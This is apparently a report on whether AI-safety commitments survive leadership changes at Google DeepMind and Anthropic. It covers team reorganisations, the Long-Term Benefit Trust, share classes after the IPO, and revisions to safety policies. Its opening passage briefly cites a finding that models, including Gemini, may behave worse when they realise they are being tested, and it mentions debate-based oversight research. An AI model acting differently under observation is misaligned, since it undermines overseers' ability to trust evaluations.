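Work that is part of a product should be fairly safe from a new chief. Removing a monitor that engineers rely on takes effort, and someone may have to explain why it was removed if an agent later misbehaves. Research on supervising AI systems more capable than people has less protection, because a new chief could cut it without making Gemini any worse in the next quarter. The team still does some of this research, mostly experiments with debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides so that a less capable judge can decide between them.

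Outsiders might not notice such a cut for some time. Shah and Farquhar write that the recent debate experiments are still unpublished, as is most of the team's work on protections. Google DeepMind had also tightened its publication rules by April 2025. According to Nolan, the Financial Times reported that internal review had become tougher, that some strategically sensitive papers faced a six-month embargo, and that work that could expose weaknesses in products had become harder to publish. The rules evidently do not block all such work, since the alignment team has published a finding that models, including Gemini, may behave worse when they realise they are being tested.

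### Responsible Innovation and the move into DeepMind

Google's responsible-AI staff have moved more often. The earliest relevant case is Responsible Innovation, a team that advised other teams on whether their projects complied with Google's AI principles. According to *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*, a January 2024 WIRED report, it stopped the release of image generators and voice-synthesis software that people could have used to make deepfakes.

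Responsible Innovation could stop products, but its formal position was weak. Every project had to pass a privacy review, while most teams could choose whether to ask Responsible Innovation for advice. Jen Gennai, who led the team, argued that early reviews were worthwhile because they prevented costly ethical breaches. Such a team needs someone who can keep persuading busy product managers to consult it.

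In 2022 Google moved the team into the compliance unit of its global affairs division and described the change as more centralised governance across its products. Some members feared the move would skew their work. By the end of January 2024 Gennai had left as head of the team and Google had split it up. This order of events is consistent with the team having depended on Gennai, but Gennai may equally have left because a split was coming.

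Three months later, in April 2024, Google reorganised its remaining responsibility teams. It announced in *Building for our AI future* that responsible-AI teams in Google Research would move into Google DeepMind, "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". Other responsibility teams had recently moved into a central Trust and Safety team, where Google said it was investing more in testing. They probably included people from Responsible Innovation, which no longer existed as a separate team. It is unclear whether anyone in Trust and Safety inherited Responsible Innovation's influence over releases.

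Google had a good argument for moving staff into DeepMind. Testers who work near the builders can examine a model before its training ends, when changes are easier, and can learn informally about features the builders have not yet documented. If a biologist finds that a half-trained model gives useful advice on growing a dangerous virus, the developers still have months to remove the relevant material from later training. If the biologist first sees the model a week before release, the developers' only practical choices may be to add a filter or delay the launch.

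### The handover of August 2026

On 5 August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as head of Google DeepMind but did not leave it. The table shows the main changes, which Pichai and Hassabis announced to staff in separate messages in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*.

| Person | Before 5 August 2026 | After |
|---|---|---|
| Demis Hassabis | Chief executive of Google DeepMind; head of Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug discovery company | Chair of Google DeepMind; chief scientist of Alphabet; still head of Isomorphic Labs |
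| Koray Kavukcuoglu | Chief technology officer of Google DeepMind; Google's chief AI architect | Senior vice president in charge of Google DeepMind; still chief AI architect |
| Jeff Dean | Google's chief scientist | Leaving to co-found a research company |

Kavukcuoglu now oversees Gemini's development, frontier AI research, and the Gemini app and developer teams, and reports to Pichai. Google DeepMind no longer has anyone with the title of chief executive. Some employees saw Kavukcuoglu's lesser title as a further loss of influence for the once-independent unit, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle*. A Google spokesperson told Nolan that the lab would keep separate leadership and research autonomy.

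This was a partial departure. Hassabis will advise Kavukcuoglu and the other leaders from the London office and work with Pichai on AGI strategy, so safety researchers can still take serious worries to a co-founder who has the attention of Alphabet's chief executive. But he has handed over "day-to-day operational responsibilities", which presumably include dividing up staff and chips. Google DeepMind is a unit of Google, so its chair probably lacks an independent board chair's power to remove the person in charge.

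Some of this authority had moved earlier, as Sutskever's had at OpenAI before he formally left. Hassabis wrote that Kavukcuoglu and other leaders had been in charge of the Gemini models "for a while", and one engineer told Nolan that Google had slowly been moving reporting lines away from Hassabis. A source told Axios that Kavukcuoglu had been more formally involved in recent model releases.

Neither message mentions the safety teams or the Frontier Safety Framework. Kavukcuoglu said the mission to build AI responsibly "does not change", as Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reported. He also said that his primary focus was delivering Google's plans for Gemini and that the lab had to work with "absolute intention and velocity". A new chief would probably promise to keep the mission whatever happened next, so that promise is weak evidence. The priority on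 Gemini is more informative because it suggests which requests for staff and chips will succeed when either is short.

By early December, only four months had passed since the change of chief. If Google DeepMind allocates compute every quarter, as OpenAI does, Kavukcuoglu had overseen at most one full round, and managers under Hassabis may already have planned those allocations. Sources described Superalignment's decline as taking place over about six months, so a similar decline at DeepMind might not yet be visible even to the people it affects.

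### The move to global affairs

The first visible change for safety staff came within weeks. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported that Google planned to move the AI responsibility team of about 90 people from Google DeepMind to global affairs in early September, as part of a wider reorganisation. Global affairs handles Google's lobbying and public policy.

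The Wall Street Journal broke the story after seeing an internal email and message board discussions. *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, a summary of the Journal's article by the whistleblower support group Blueprint for Free Speech, reports that the staff feared their research would become less independent. They also feared that they would lose access to the work of Gemini's developers and so would not know which questions to ask. Some asked to transfer to research teams that were staying in DeepMind, and Google refused.

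Google denied that the change would affect its safety programmes. It said many teams across the company worked on safety, and that bringing the responsibility teams closer together was "strengthening their ability to inform safety for our models and products".

Google justified moving teams in 2024 by the value of being near the models, whereas in 2026 it emphasised the value of being near other responsibility teams. Both can be useful, and a company may reasonably want more of one after a few years of the other. But worried staff opposed the 2026 move with almost exactly the argument Google had made in 2024. Since Google had said that closeness to the models mattered, it would need to show that the team still sees them early. It is not clear from the public accounts how many of the 90 had arrived in the 2024 move.

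There is a reasonable case for having testers outside the lab. Companies often have internal auditors report to someone other than the manager whose accounts they check. While the responsibility team was in DeepMind, its managers ultimately answered to the person in charge of releasing Gemini. Now that the team is in global affairs, they answer to someone else, who may find it easier to support an unwelcome result.

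But global affairs has its own interests. Suppose the team finds that some teenagers become more anxious after months of talking to a chatbot, while Google's lobbyists are arguing that a proposed law on chatbots is unnecessary. The division's head would then have a reason to delay the study or narrow the next one. Moving the team elsewhere, such as to an audit department that reports to Alphabet's board, would have separated the testers from Gemini's developers without putting them in the same division as the lobbyists.

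The refused transfers may matter as much as the new reporting line. Google may have refused them simply to keep the team together, but staff who wanted to remain near the research can still leave the company. According to Nolan, Zeki found that a quarter of the researchers and engineers who had left DeepMind in the past year went to Anthropic. The Stanford research on young firms suggested that the longest-serving employees were the most likely to leave after a company changed how it managed its staff. If experienced testers leave, Google could still have a team of 90, but one that knows much less about how to find a dangerous capability.

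The handover may not have caused the move, despite the timing. A reorganisation of this size usually takes more than a month to plan, and Blueprint for Free Speech describes it as part of a broader integration of DeepMind with Google. Pichai may have decided on both changes because he wanted a more closely integrated lab. Fee, Hadlock and Pierce raised the same problem about new chief executives. Even so, Hassabis may have been able to resist the integration while he ran the lab. No public account shows whether he objected.

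The change also doesn't fit one expectation from the research on founders, that structures outlast budgets. The reporting line moved within about a month, but no cuts to either team's staff or compute have been reported. However, outsiders notice a new reporting line much more easily than a budget cut, and 90 people discussed this one on a message board. Google could have reduced either team's compute over the summer without the public finding out.

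Moving the responsibility team also makes the Frontier Safety Framework harder to run as before. The team's biological, chemical and nuclear tests cover some of the most severe dangers the framework is meant to address, and the testers now work in a different division from the alignment researchers who help assess the results. The two groups can still work together, as other teams across Google do, but delays are more likely if every request for early access to a model has to go through another division's managers.

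Google does not seem to have published anything since September about how the team's staffing or access has changed. Its risk reports on new models could state when the testers first received the model, whether they had the same access as DeepMind's own researchers, and what changed because of their findings. Responsible Innovation lasted at most about two years after it moved to global affairs, so a fair comparison with the AI responsibility team would have to wait until about 2028.

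## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust after its first trustees left

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust owns a share that lets it choose most of the company's directors. Anthropic therefore could not reorganize it by sending an email, as Google did when it moved its AI responsibility team to another division. Four of the first five trustees have left since 2023, and the trust has kept and used its powers. But the founders who created it still run Anthropic, so it has never had to deal with a chief executive who cares less about safety than they do.

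### How the trust chooses directors

In an ordinary company, stockholders elect the directors, the directors choose the chief executive, and the chief executive hires everyone else. Stockholders who think the directors are giving up too much profit can replace them.

Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation only partly changes this. Stavros Gadinis, a Berkeley law professor, told the Associated Press that Twitter's directors had a duty to accept Elon Musk's very high offer even if they thought he was the wrong owner. Directors of a public benefit corporation can weigh such an offer against the interests of other people. But they do not have to give safety any particular weight, and stockholders can still vote them out.

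The trust takes part of the vote for directors away from stockholders. In 2023 Anthropic created a special class of stock, Class T, and gave all of it to the trust. Class T has almost no financial value, but its holder can elect and remove a set number of directors. Anthropic's outside lawyers wrote on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance that this number was to start at one of five directors and rise to two and then three, with each step coming after a set time or once Anthropic had raised a set amount of money. Anthropic promised that the trust would elect a majority within four years in any event.

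Anthropic started slowly because it thought that a young company works best with few people to consult, and because it wanted time to correct mistakes in an untested structure. The idea was almost as old as the company. The documents for its first large fundraising round, in 2021, provided for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" that would elect its first director in 2023.

The trust has five seats. Trustees serve one-year terms and hold no stake in Anthropic. When they elect a successor, they must consult the company's directors and chief executive, but they make the final choice. A new chief executive who disliked the trust could therefore argue against a candidate but not veto one.

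The trustees are also entitled to advance notice of certain actions that could significantly change the company or its business. They can ask for any information or resources they reasonably need. Anthropic can refuse in some cases, such as when a request would expose confidential customer information or take clearly unreasonable effort.

Most trusts have beneficiaries who can sue if the trustees neglect their duties. Anthropic's trust instead has a purpose, which matches the company's own, so its founding agreement lets the company and certain groups of large, long-standing stockholders enforce the trust. The general public, whom the trust is meant to protect, is not among those listed. A critic writing in *Anthropic's certificate of incorporation* worried that the stockholders' role gave investors a way to control the trustees. The critic later reported that an independent person had said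 such clauses are normal in Delaware and matter only if the trust breaks its own rules.

Accounts of the trust's power over Anthropic's decisions seem to conflict. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, describes a trust that can stop company decisions. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that Anthropic's securities filing explicitly denies the trustees authority over daily management and strategy. Both can be right if the trust works through the directors it can choose and remove. The trustees cannot cancel a model's release themselves, but they can replace directors who refuse to cancel it.

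### Nine trustees in three years

Jason Matheny stepped down in December 2023 to avoid conflicts of interest with RAND's policy work, which he oversaw as head of the research organisation. Paul Christiano left in April 2024 to join the US government's AI Safety Institute. Neither seems to have left over a disagreement with Anthropic. The trust then had three members for more than a year.

| Trustee | Main background | Joined | Left |
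|---|---|---|---|
| Jason Matheny | Head of RAND | 2023 | December 2023 |
| Paul Christiano | Founder of the Alignment Research Center, which studies AI safety | 2023 | April 2024 |
| Kanika Bahl | Head of Evidence Action, a global health charity | 2023 | By October 2026 |
| Zach Robinson | Interim head of the charity Effective Ventures US | 2023 | By October 2026 |
| Neil Buddy Shah | Head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative | 2023 | Still chair |
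| Richard Fontaine | Head of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank | June 2025 | Still serving |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Former California Supreme Court justice | January 2026 | August 2026 |
| Ben Bernanke | Economist and former chair of the Federal Reserve | July 2026 | Still serving |
| Christopher Stubbs | Harvard astrophysicist | October 2026 | Still serving |

The later trustees come from different fields than the first five, three of whom ran charities and one of whom was an AI safety researcher. Their successors include a national security specialist, a judge, an economist and a physicist. The judge, Cuéllar, has since left, and no current trustee comes from the law. Stubbs, the physicist, also belongs to JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government on defence (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*).

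None of the four current trustees has made a career in AI safety, although it is the first field of expertise that Anthropic lists for trustees in its filing. Mowshowitz concluded that the trust still looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. This may matter less than it seems, because the trustees' main job is to judge potential directors, and Shah or Bernanke may well do that better than an alignment researcher. But the trust also needs someone who can notice when a director's reassurances about a model make no technical sense. The trustees can ask the company for expert help, but they would then be relying on the company they are supposed to check.

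The rule against conflicts of interest may have contributed to the change. Many people who know AI safety well work for AI companies, their funders or governments that regulate them, while a retired central banker has fewer such ties.

Cuéllar's move to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer raises a different problem, which is that a trustee who hopes for a well-paid job at the company has a financial interest in pleasing it, even without owning any of its shares. There is no sign that the prospect of a job affected anything Cuéllar did as a trustee. Requiring former trustees to wait two years before working for Anthropic would remove most of this financial interest.

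Research on founders suggested that people who resemble the first holder of a post tend to stay in it longest. The trust loosely fits this pattern. Fontaine, who like Matheny led a policy research institute, has served since June 2025, while Cuéllar, the first judge among the trustees, served about seven months. This is weak evidence, because there have been so few trustees and a job offer can explain Cuéllar's exit.

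### The slow route to a board majority

The trust has appointed four directors, all after Matheny and Christiano had left. The table compares how many of its appointees were on the board at each point with how many seats it was due to control. The entitlements come from a 2024 schedule quoted in the critical post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, which put the increases in July and November 2024.

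| Director | Background | Appointed | Trust's appointees on the board | Seats the trust was due to control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jay Kreps | Co-founder of the software company Confluent | May 2024 | 1 | 1 of 5 |
| Reed Hastings | Co-founder of Netflix | May 2025 | 2 | 3 of 5 |
| Chris Liddell | Former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors | February 2026 | 3 | A majority |
| Vas Narasimhan | Chief executive of the drug company Novartis | 14 April 2026 | 4 | A majority |

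After Narasimhan's appointment, directors chosen by the trust held four of the board's seven seats. The other three directors were Dario Amodei, the chief executive, his sister Daniela Amodei, the president, and Yasmin Razavi. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) attributes the two Amodeis' seats to holders of common stock and Razavi's to investors with preferred stock. Anthropic had not stated who appointed Liddell, so loops inferred by elimination that the trust had. Anthropic's own announcement supports this, because it said that directors appointed by the trust now made up a majority, which on a board of seven means at least four. Since stockholders held the other three seats, Liddell had to be one of the four.

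If the 2024 schedule held, the trust could have appointed a majority of the board by November of that year, but it took another 17 months to do so. Anthropic's reasons for phasing in the trust's power explain why the schedule was gradual, but not why the trust fell behind it. The trustees may simply have been careful. Anthropic took a year to find the first five trustees, and suitable directors are probably just as hard to find. The trust was also short of members for much of the time.

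The trust's majority on the board lasted less than seven weeks. Kreps resigned in May 2026, presumably because of a conflict of interest, according to loops, and by 7 October the trust had still not replaced him. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by stockholders. Under the company's charter at the time, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest in the matter. So for more than four months the trust had the right to a majority but did not have one.

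This probably did no harm, since there is no public sign that the board split that way on any vote. But it shows that, with a majority of one, the trust loses control whenever one of its directors resigns, falls ill or has to sit out a vote. Anthropic's November filing described the trust's directors as a majority of the board's "authorized members", which would be true even if a seat were empty.

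Critics have also questioned the trust's choice of directors. *What could be more topical on the EAF than the theory*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarises a critic's argument that Anthropic's governance is weak, opaque and influenced by investors, and that at least one of the trust's directors has shown no visible interest in the risk of human extinction. Narasimhan's work is at least relevant to safety, since he has overseen the development and approval of more than 35 medicines, and drug companies have to show regulators that a product is safe before they sell it. But that experience may not prepare a director to insist on safety rules that no regulator enforces.

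### The people who created the trust have not left

The trust survived the loss of most of its first members, but its main champions were Anthropic's founders. They wrote an early version into the company's first large investment round and then gave the trust a growing share of the board. All seven founders still jointly hold the company's controlling vote. Dario Amodei is chief executive, and Daniela Amodei is president and chairs the board.

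So far the founders and the trust have presumably wanted much the same things. The trustees have not had to choose between a chief executive's plan and their own view of safety, at least in public. *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) proposed a harder test for investors to watch for, whether the people with authority to pause a release still use it after the company has missed a revenue target. That test could come while the founders are still there, but it would be evidence about the trust only if directors refused a release against the chief executive's wishes, rather than Dario Amodei refusing to release a profitable model himself.

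OpenAI's history suggests that a clear legal right to dismiss a chief executive may not be enough to make the dismissal last. Its board dismissed Altman, and a staff revolt reversed the decision within days. Directors chosen by Anthropic's trust could win a vote to dismiss a popular chief executive and then face a similar revolt. They would be in a stronger position if they had already explained to the staff what the chief executive had done wrong, which OpenAI's board largely failed to do.

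The trust also has no safety budget to protect, since its founding documents do not promise a number of researchers or a share of compute. Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, is a separate document. The trust could therefore keep all its powers while Anthropic devoted fewer researchers and less compute to safety. The trust has met one part of the standard for a commitment kept in substance, because it has continued to choose directors since its first members left. No public evidence yet shows whether those directors have changed how Anthropic spends its money or when it releases its models.

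### Who can overrule the trust

The most serious criticism of the trust has been that stockholders can change it without its consent. The lawyers who helped to design it described three ways to amend it:

- The trustees and the stockholders can agree on a change.
- The trustees and the board can agree on one, but only until the trust gains the power to elect a majority of directors.
- A large enough supermajority of stockholders can act alone.

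Closing the route through the board makes sense, because otherwise the trustees could choose a board and then agree with it to rewrite their own powers. The route through a supermajority is controversial because the trustees' right to choose directors gives them little power if the people who would lose from its use can abolish it. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* describes the 2024 schedule for the trust's board seats as encouraging, but still expresses concern about investors' power over the trust.

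Anthropic presented this supermajority override as a "failsafe" for an experiment. The trust's designers wanted a structure that would be hard to undo in a crisis, but they thought they were unlikely to have got everything right the first time. As a compromise, they made the required supermajority rise as the trust gained power, because by then the company would have more experience with the structure and the stakes would be higher. This is a reasonable answer to the claim that any override makes the trust worthless, but whether the threshold is high enough depends on the percentage and on who holds the shares.

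Outsiders could not check either for a long time. In October 2026, loops examined the charter and found no way for other stockholders to override the trust. Turning the trust's share into an ordinary one required the trust's consent and supermajorities of several classes of stock. loops concluded that the override had to be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published. The trust also seemed to be a party to an unpublished voting agreement, which could in principle oblige it to appoint certain people. There is no evidence that it does, but loops argued that a company whose stated purpose is to benefit humanity should let the public see who controls it.

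### What the stock market listing changed

Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026. On the 20th, it announced the sale of 1.127 billion shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company estimated it would keep about $117 billion from this offering and a concurrent private sale. Anthropic arranged its stock so that investors who bought shares on the open market gained almost no influence over the company, though such investors usually gain some.

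Anthropic's *S-1/A-3* (2026), its amended filing of 17 November, describes five classes of stock. The trust still holds Class T. Class F is a single share held by a company that the seven founders own. It carries 50.1 percent of the general vote and also decides the election of every director the trust does not choose. Employees other than the founders receive Class E, which has votes only on limited matters. The public buys Class A, which has one vote a share. Class N, held mainly by business partners, has no votes except where the law requires them.

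Anthropic warned investors that holders of Class A stock "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" put to stockholders, according to a passage quoted in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Anthropic called its structure "novel" and gave the risks of its governance their own part of the filing. The company is also a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules, a status that exempts companies from some requirements for independent directors.

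Founders often keep control this way. In 2025, 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States had more than one class of stock, according to data cited by Lichtenberg. Anthropic is unusual because its founders have a majority of the general vote but can fill only a minority of the board.

Before the listing, investors holding preferred stock chose one director, Razavi. The founders' vote now decides that seat and the other two outside the trust's control.

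The listing replaced the danger that outside investors would override the trust with the danger that the founders would do so with other stockholders' support. Suppose that overriding it took 75 percent of all stockholder votes and that the founders' share counted towards this, as it does on most matters. Everyone else together would have at most 49.9 percent, so they could not override the trust without the founders. The founders would need another 24.9 percent, or about half of the remaining votes. At a threshold of 85 percent, they would need about 70 percent of the remaining votes.

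The actual rule seems to give employees a say too, since Popular AI described their stock as carrying votes on specified protections. If Mowshowitz is right that overruling the trust takes founders and employees together, the founders need the employees to agree. Many of them joined Anthropic because of its safety mission and might refuse. But most presumably own shares or hope to, and employees whose savings depend on the share price have some of the same interests as investors.

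Commercial partners have less power over the trust than their investments suggest. Amazon agreed to limit its stake to 12 percent, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, and both Amazon and Google hold non-voting stock. They can still apply financial pressure. Rijo reported that Google could tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, which would give Anthropic's executives a reason to avoid delaying a product. That pressure has probably eased since the listing. Zinner reported that Google's remaining funding commitment was then $10 billion, less than a tenth of what Anthropic expected to keep from the share sale.

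The founders' share ends once fewer than three of the seven have been members of their joint company for 90 days, according to Lichtenberg, whereas the trust's share has no expiry date. Four founders could therefore leave without reducing the 50.1 percent vote. A majority of the remaining founders decides how to use it, so with three left, two people would control it. If the remaining founders could not agree, the share's votes would follow the split among Class A holders.

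When a fifth founder leaves, the founders' share disappears and the trust becomes the only special voter with power over the board. The trust may then be less secure than Mowshowitz suggests, because the founders' votes would no longer protect it from the other stockholders. If the power to overrule the trust passes to ordinary stockholders, large investment funds could end an arrangement they could never change before. Whether the trust outlasts its champions may depend mostly on the size of the supermajority required at that point. Companies owned by charitable foundations reached this stage long ago.

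### A new chief executive halves the safety staff

Suppose Dario Amodei retires in 2029 while the other six founders stay. The new chief executive has a seat on the board and wants to cut Anthropic's safety staff from 600 people to 300, to pay for more engineers. The trust's five seats and its four board seats are all full.

The chief executive can begin without a vote, because staffing is a management decision. The trustees might not hear of the plan in advance. They are entitled to notice of actions that could significantly alter the company, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model, but a cut in one department probably does not qualify. The table shows who could respond, assuming that the trustees decide by simple majority.

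| Who | What they could do | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| Board of directors | Order the chief executive to stop, or appoint a new one | 4 of 7 directors |
| Trustees | Replace any of their four directors who will not act | 3 of 5 trustees |
| Founders | Replace any of the other three directors | A majority of the remaining founders, here 4 of 6 |
| Founders and employees | Overrule the trust, if Mowshowitz is right | The founders' share and the required employee vote |
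| Public stockholders | Sell their shares, or vote without being able to win | None that would be enough |

If all four of the trust's directors object, they can stop the cut by four votes to three, even if every founder supports the chief executive. If one of the four agrees with the chief executive, the cut goes ahead by the same margin. Three trustees could then replace that director. This might take months, judging by how long Kreps's seat was empty, but the chief executive could dismiss 300 people in an afternoon. A board that reversed the decision the following spring would have to hire a new team, because the best of the old one would have found other jobs.

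A vacancy could be just as damaging. With only three of the trust's directors in place, the vote might split three to three, and the chief executive would break the tie on their own plan if the tie-breaking rule in the October charter still applied.

The founders could help without using their share. If six founders objected publicly or threatened to resign, a new chief executive would find that hard to ignore. But if the founders agreed with the cut, they could not force it through alone. They would have to persuade one of the trust's directors or ask the employees to help them overrule the trust, and 600 of those employees would be voting on the future of their own department.

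The chief executive could avoid nearly all of this by cutting more slowly. If 20 percent of the safety staff left each year and Anthropic hired no replacements, the number would fall from 600 to 307 in three years, and the directors would have no proposal to vote against. The trustees could stop this only if they regularly asked how many people worked on safety and treated a steady decline as a reason to question the directors. They could ask for those figures now, while the founders still run the company and would presumably provide them.

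The trust would have had its best chance to prevent the cut before the new chief executive started. The board chooses the chief executive, so four directors who cared about the safety staff could have asked each candidate about their plans for the staff and rejected those who gave poor answers. The directors would still have had to judge which candidates meant what they said.

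## Commitments changed while their authors were still in charge

DeepMind's founders sold their company to Google in 2014 on condition that Google set up an ethics board and kept their technology out of military use. Anthropic's founders promised in 2023 to stop training or releasing models whenever their safeguards fell short. Neither promise survives in its original form, although Demis Hassabis ran DeepMind until August 2026 and Anthropic's founders still run their company. A leader's departure therefore cannot be the whole explanation for why commitments lapse. These two cases do not show how often promises lapse while the leaders who made them are still in charge, since the cases attract attention mainly because the promises changed.

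### What DeepMind's founders asked of Google

Google bought DeepMind for $600 million, according to *DeepMind and Google*. A few weeks after the sale, the Center for Journalism Ethics' *Do data robots need their own set of ethics?* noted that DeepMind itself had stipulated an ethics board, which was meant to oversee the safety of the technology. One possible motive was co-founder Shane Legg's view of AI, which in 2011 he had singled out as the greatest risk among technologies that could wipe out humanity.

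Outsiders learned almost nothing about the board. *Deep Mind* (2018), a repost of a Guardian article, reports that DeepMind refused to disclose who sat on it, what it discussed or whether it had officially met. The newspaper asked repeatedly and got one answer on the record, at a press conference in January 2016, when Hassabis said that DeepMind had convened the board and that it was "progressing very well". The secrecy may have protected the members from lobbying, but it also kept outsiders from knowing whether they ever restrained Google.

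DeepMind's managers later sought more independence through a new legal structure. Their proposals included a partial spin-out and a structure of the kind that non-profit groups use. Alphabet ended the talks in late April 2021, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021). An ethics board made up mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work instead.

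The request for a new structure suggests that the founders did not think the 2014 terms protected them enough. Hassabis seems to have wanted a stronger arrangement and did not get it, so this is not a clear example of a founder changing his mind. Alphabet owned the lab he ran, and the founders had most of their bargaining power before they sold it.

### Google's pledge on weapons and surveillance

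Google made a broader promise in 2018, after employees protested against its work on software to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. It published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violated international norms. In February 2025 it removed both exclusions. Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior vice president, announced the new principles in a joint blog post.

They argued that countries were competing for leadership in AI in a more complicated political world, and that democracies should lead. Companies and governments that shared democratic values should therefore, they said, work together on AI that supports national security, among other aims. Google would now rely on human oversight and on accepted principles of international law and human rights.

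The new principles are harder for employees to use when objecting to a project. In 2024 an engineer asked to work on missile guidance could have pointed to a sentence that forbade it. After the change, the engineer would have to argue that the project lacked oversight or breached international law, and executives would decide who was right.

Business Insider reported that some employees mocked the change on an internal message board. About 200 DeepMind employees had already signed a letter in May 2024 asking Google to end its military contracts, according to Time.

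Alex Turner, a DeepMind alignment researcher, resigned in 2026 after trying and failing to stop a Google agreement with the US Department of War. *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age* reports that the agreement let the department use Google's models for essentially whatever the government wanted, including autonomous weapons, and contrasts it with the condition Hassabis set in 2014. On that account, the ban on military use has lapsed and the ethics board survives in name at most.

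### What Anthropic promised in 2023

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, took effect on 19 September 2023. It defined AI Safety Levels, modelled loosely on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous organisms (Anthropic, 2023). Each level paired a set of dangerous capabilities with the safeguards they required. A level 3 model, for instance, would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, and Anthropic could not train it further until it had made the model very hard for criminals to steal.

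Anthropic promised to test its models every time their effective compute (compute adjusted for improvements in training methods) grew fourfold. It also aimed to design the tests with a sixfold margin, so that a model would trigger a warning well before it became dangerous. If a model would first trigger a warning at 100 units of effective compute, it would become dangerous at about 600, and the next test would come by 400.

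Anthropic promised to pause training if a test showed warning signs and the next level's safeguards were not ready. It could resume once the safeguards were in place, or sooner if closer analysis showed that the test had been set too cautiously. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

In a footnote, Anthropic wrote that other companies' dangerous models did not make it acceptable for its own to be dangerous. It allowed for loosening the rules only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, and only in consultation with governments. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement for the British government, the company said it was adopting the policy "unilaterally" and called the promise to pause perhaps the policy's most notable part.

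### Smaller changes before the rewrite

Anthropic first made a general concession to competition in October 2024, in the second version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research group GovAI, points out that this version let the company lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. Unlike the earlier exception, this one did not require an emergency. If Anthropic used it, the company would have to press the US government to act.

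The same version lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six. In its revision log, Anthropic (2026) admitted that its latest tests had been three days late under the old rule, and argued that rushing made tests worse. It also dropped the sixfold margin because nobody could yet predict capabilities well enough to guarantee one.

In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its level 3 security standard, which no longer required the company to stop sophisticated employees from stealing a model. Anthropic argued that criminals were more likely to bypass a model's safeguards than to steal the model. That same month it applied the level 3 safeguards for the first time. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards.

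### What became weaker, stronger or conditional

The third version took effect on 24 February 2026. The table compares it with the 2023 text.

| Subject | 2023 | February 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Pause or delay whenever safeguards fall short | Delay required only in two situations that depend on rivals | Weaker and conditional |
| Paying for a pause | Plan finances so that a pause is affordable | No equivalent | Weaker |
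| Future danger levels | Define the next level's tests before training models at the current one | Recommendations for the whole industry, plus company plans | Weaker |
| Level 3 safeguards | Promised for future models | Maintained whatever rivals do | Kept |
| Public reporting | Share test results where possible | A report on overall risk every three to six months, covering some unreleased models | Stronger |
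| Outside review | No general requirement | Required for heavily redacted reports on the most capable models | Stronger |
| Rivals' risks as a reason to proceed | Rejected, except in an extreme emergency | Allowed; the board and the trust must approve if it plays a major role | Weaker, with a new check |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes in an appendix the two situations in which the company will delay. Both involve a model that could, for example, fit two years of AI progress into one. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no rival will soon have one, it will delay until it can argue strongly that the risk of catastrophe is contained. If it has strong evidence that every rival with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own safety matches theirs.

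Neither rule covers a close race in which safety standards differ. Suppose five companies are about to build such a model, and four have excellent safeguards but the fifth does not. The first rule does not apply because Anthropic has no clear lead, and the second does not apply because of the fifth company, so Anthropic has no duty to wait. Anthropic also promised to make a significant effort to match another company's better safeguard if the cost was comparable, but not necessarily to delay a model to do so.

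Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. In April it clarified that it remained free to pause in other circumstances, and gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. The July version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), guarantees access to fully unredacted risk reports to at least 200 employees, down from all staff with regular clearance. Anthropic said it made this change because some information was sensitive and the company had grown.

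### Anthropic's case for the change

In the revised policy, Anthropic argued that if it alone stopped development, the developers with the weakest safeguards would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic (2026) said in announcing the change that it had hoped in 2023 that governments would act once models became visibly dangerous. It said that governments had moved slowly and that no single company could provide some of the protection it had envisaged for later levels. The research organisation RAND had concluded that its highest standard of security for AI models was "currently not possible".

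The tests had also been less conclusive than Anthropic expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that the risk was high either. Slower laboratory studies finished only after more powerful models had come out. A company that stopped on such evidence would have had trouble persuading others to follow.

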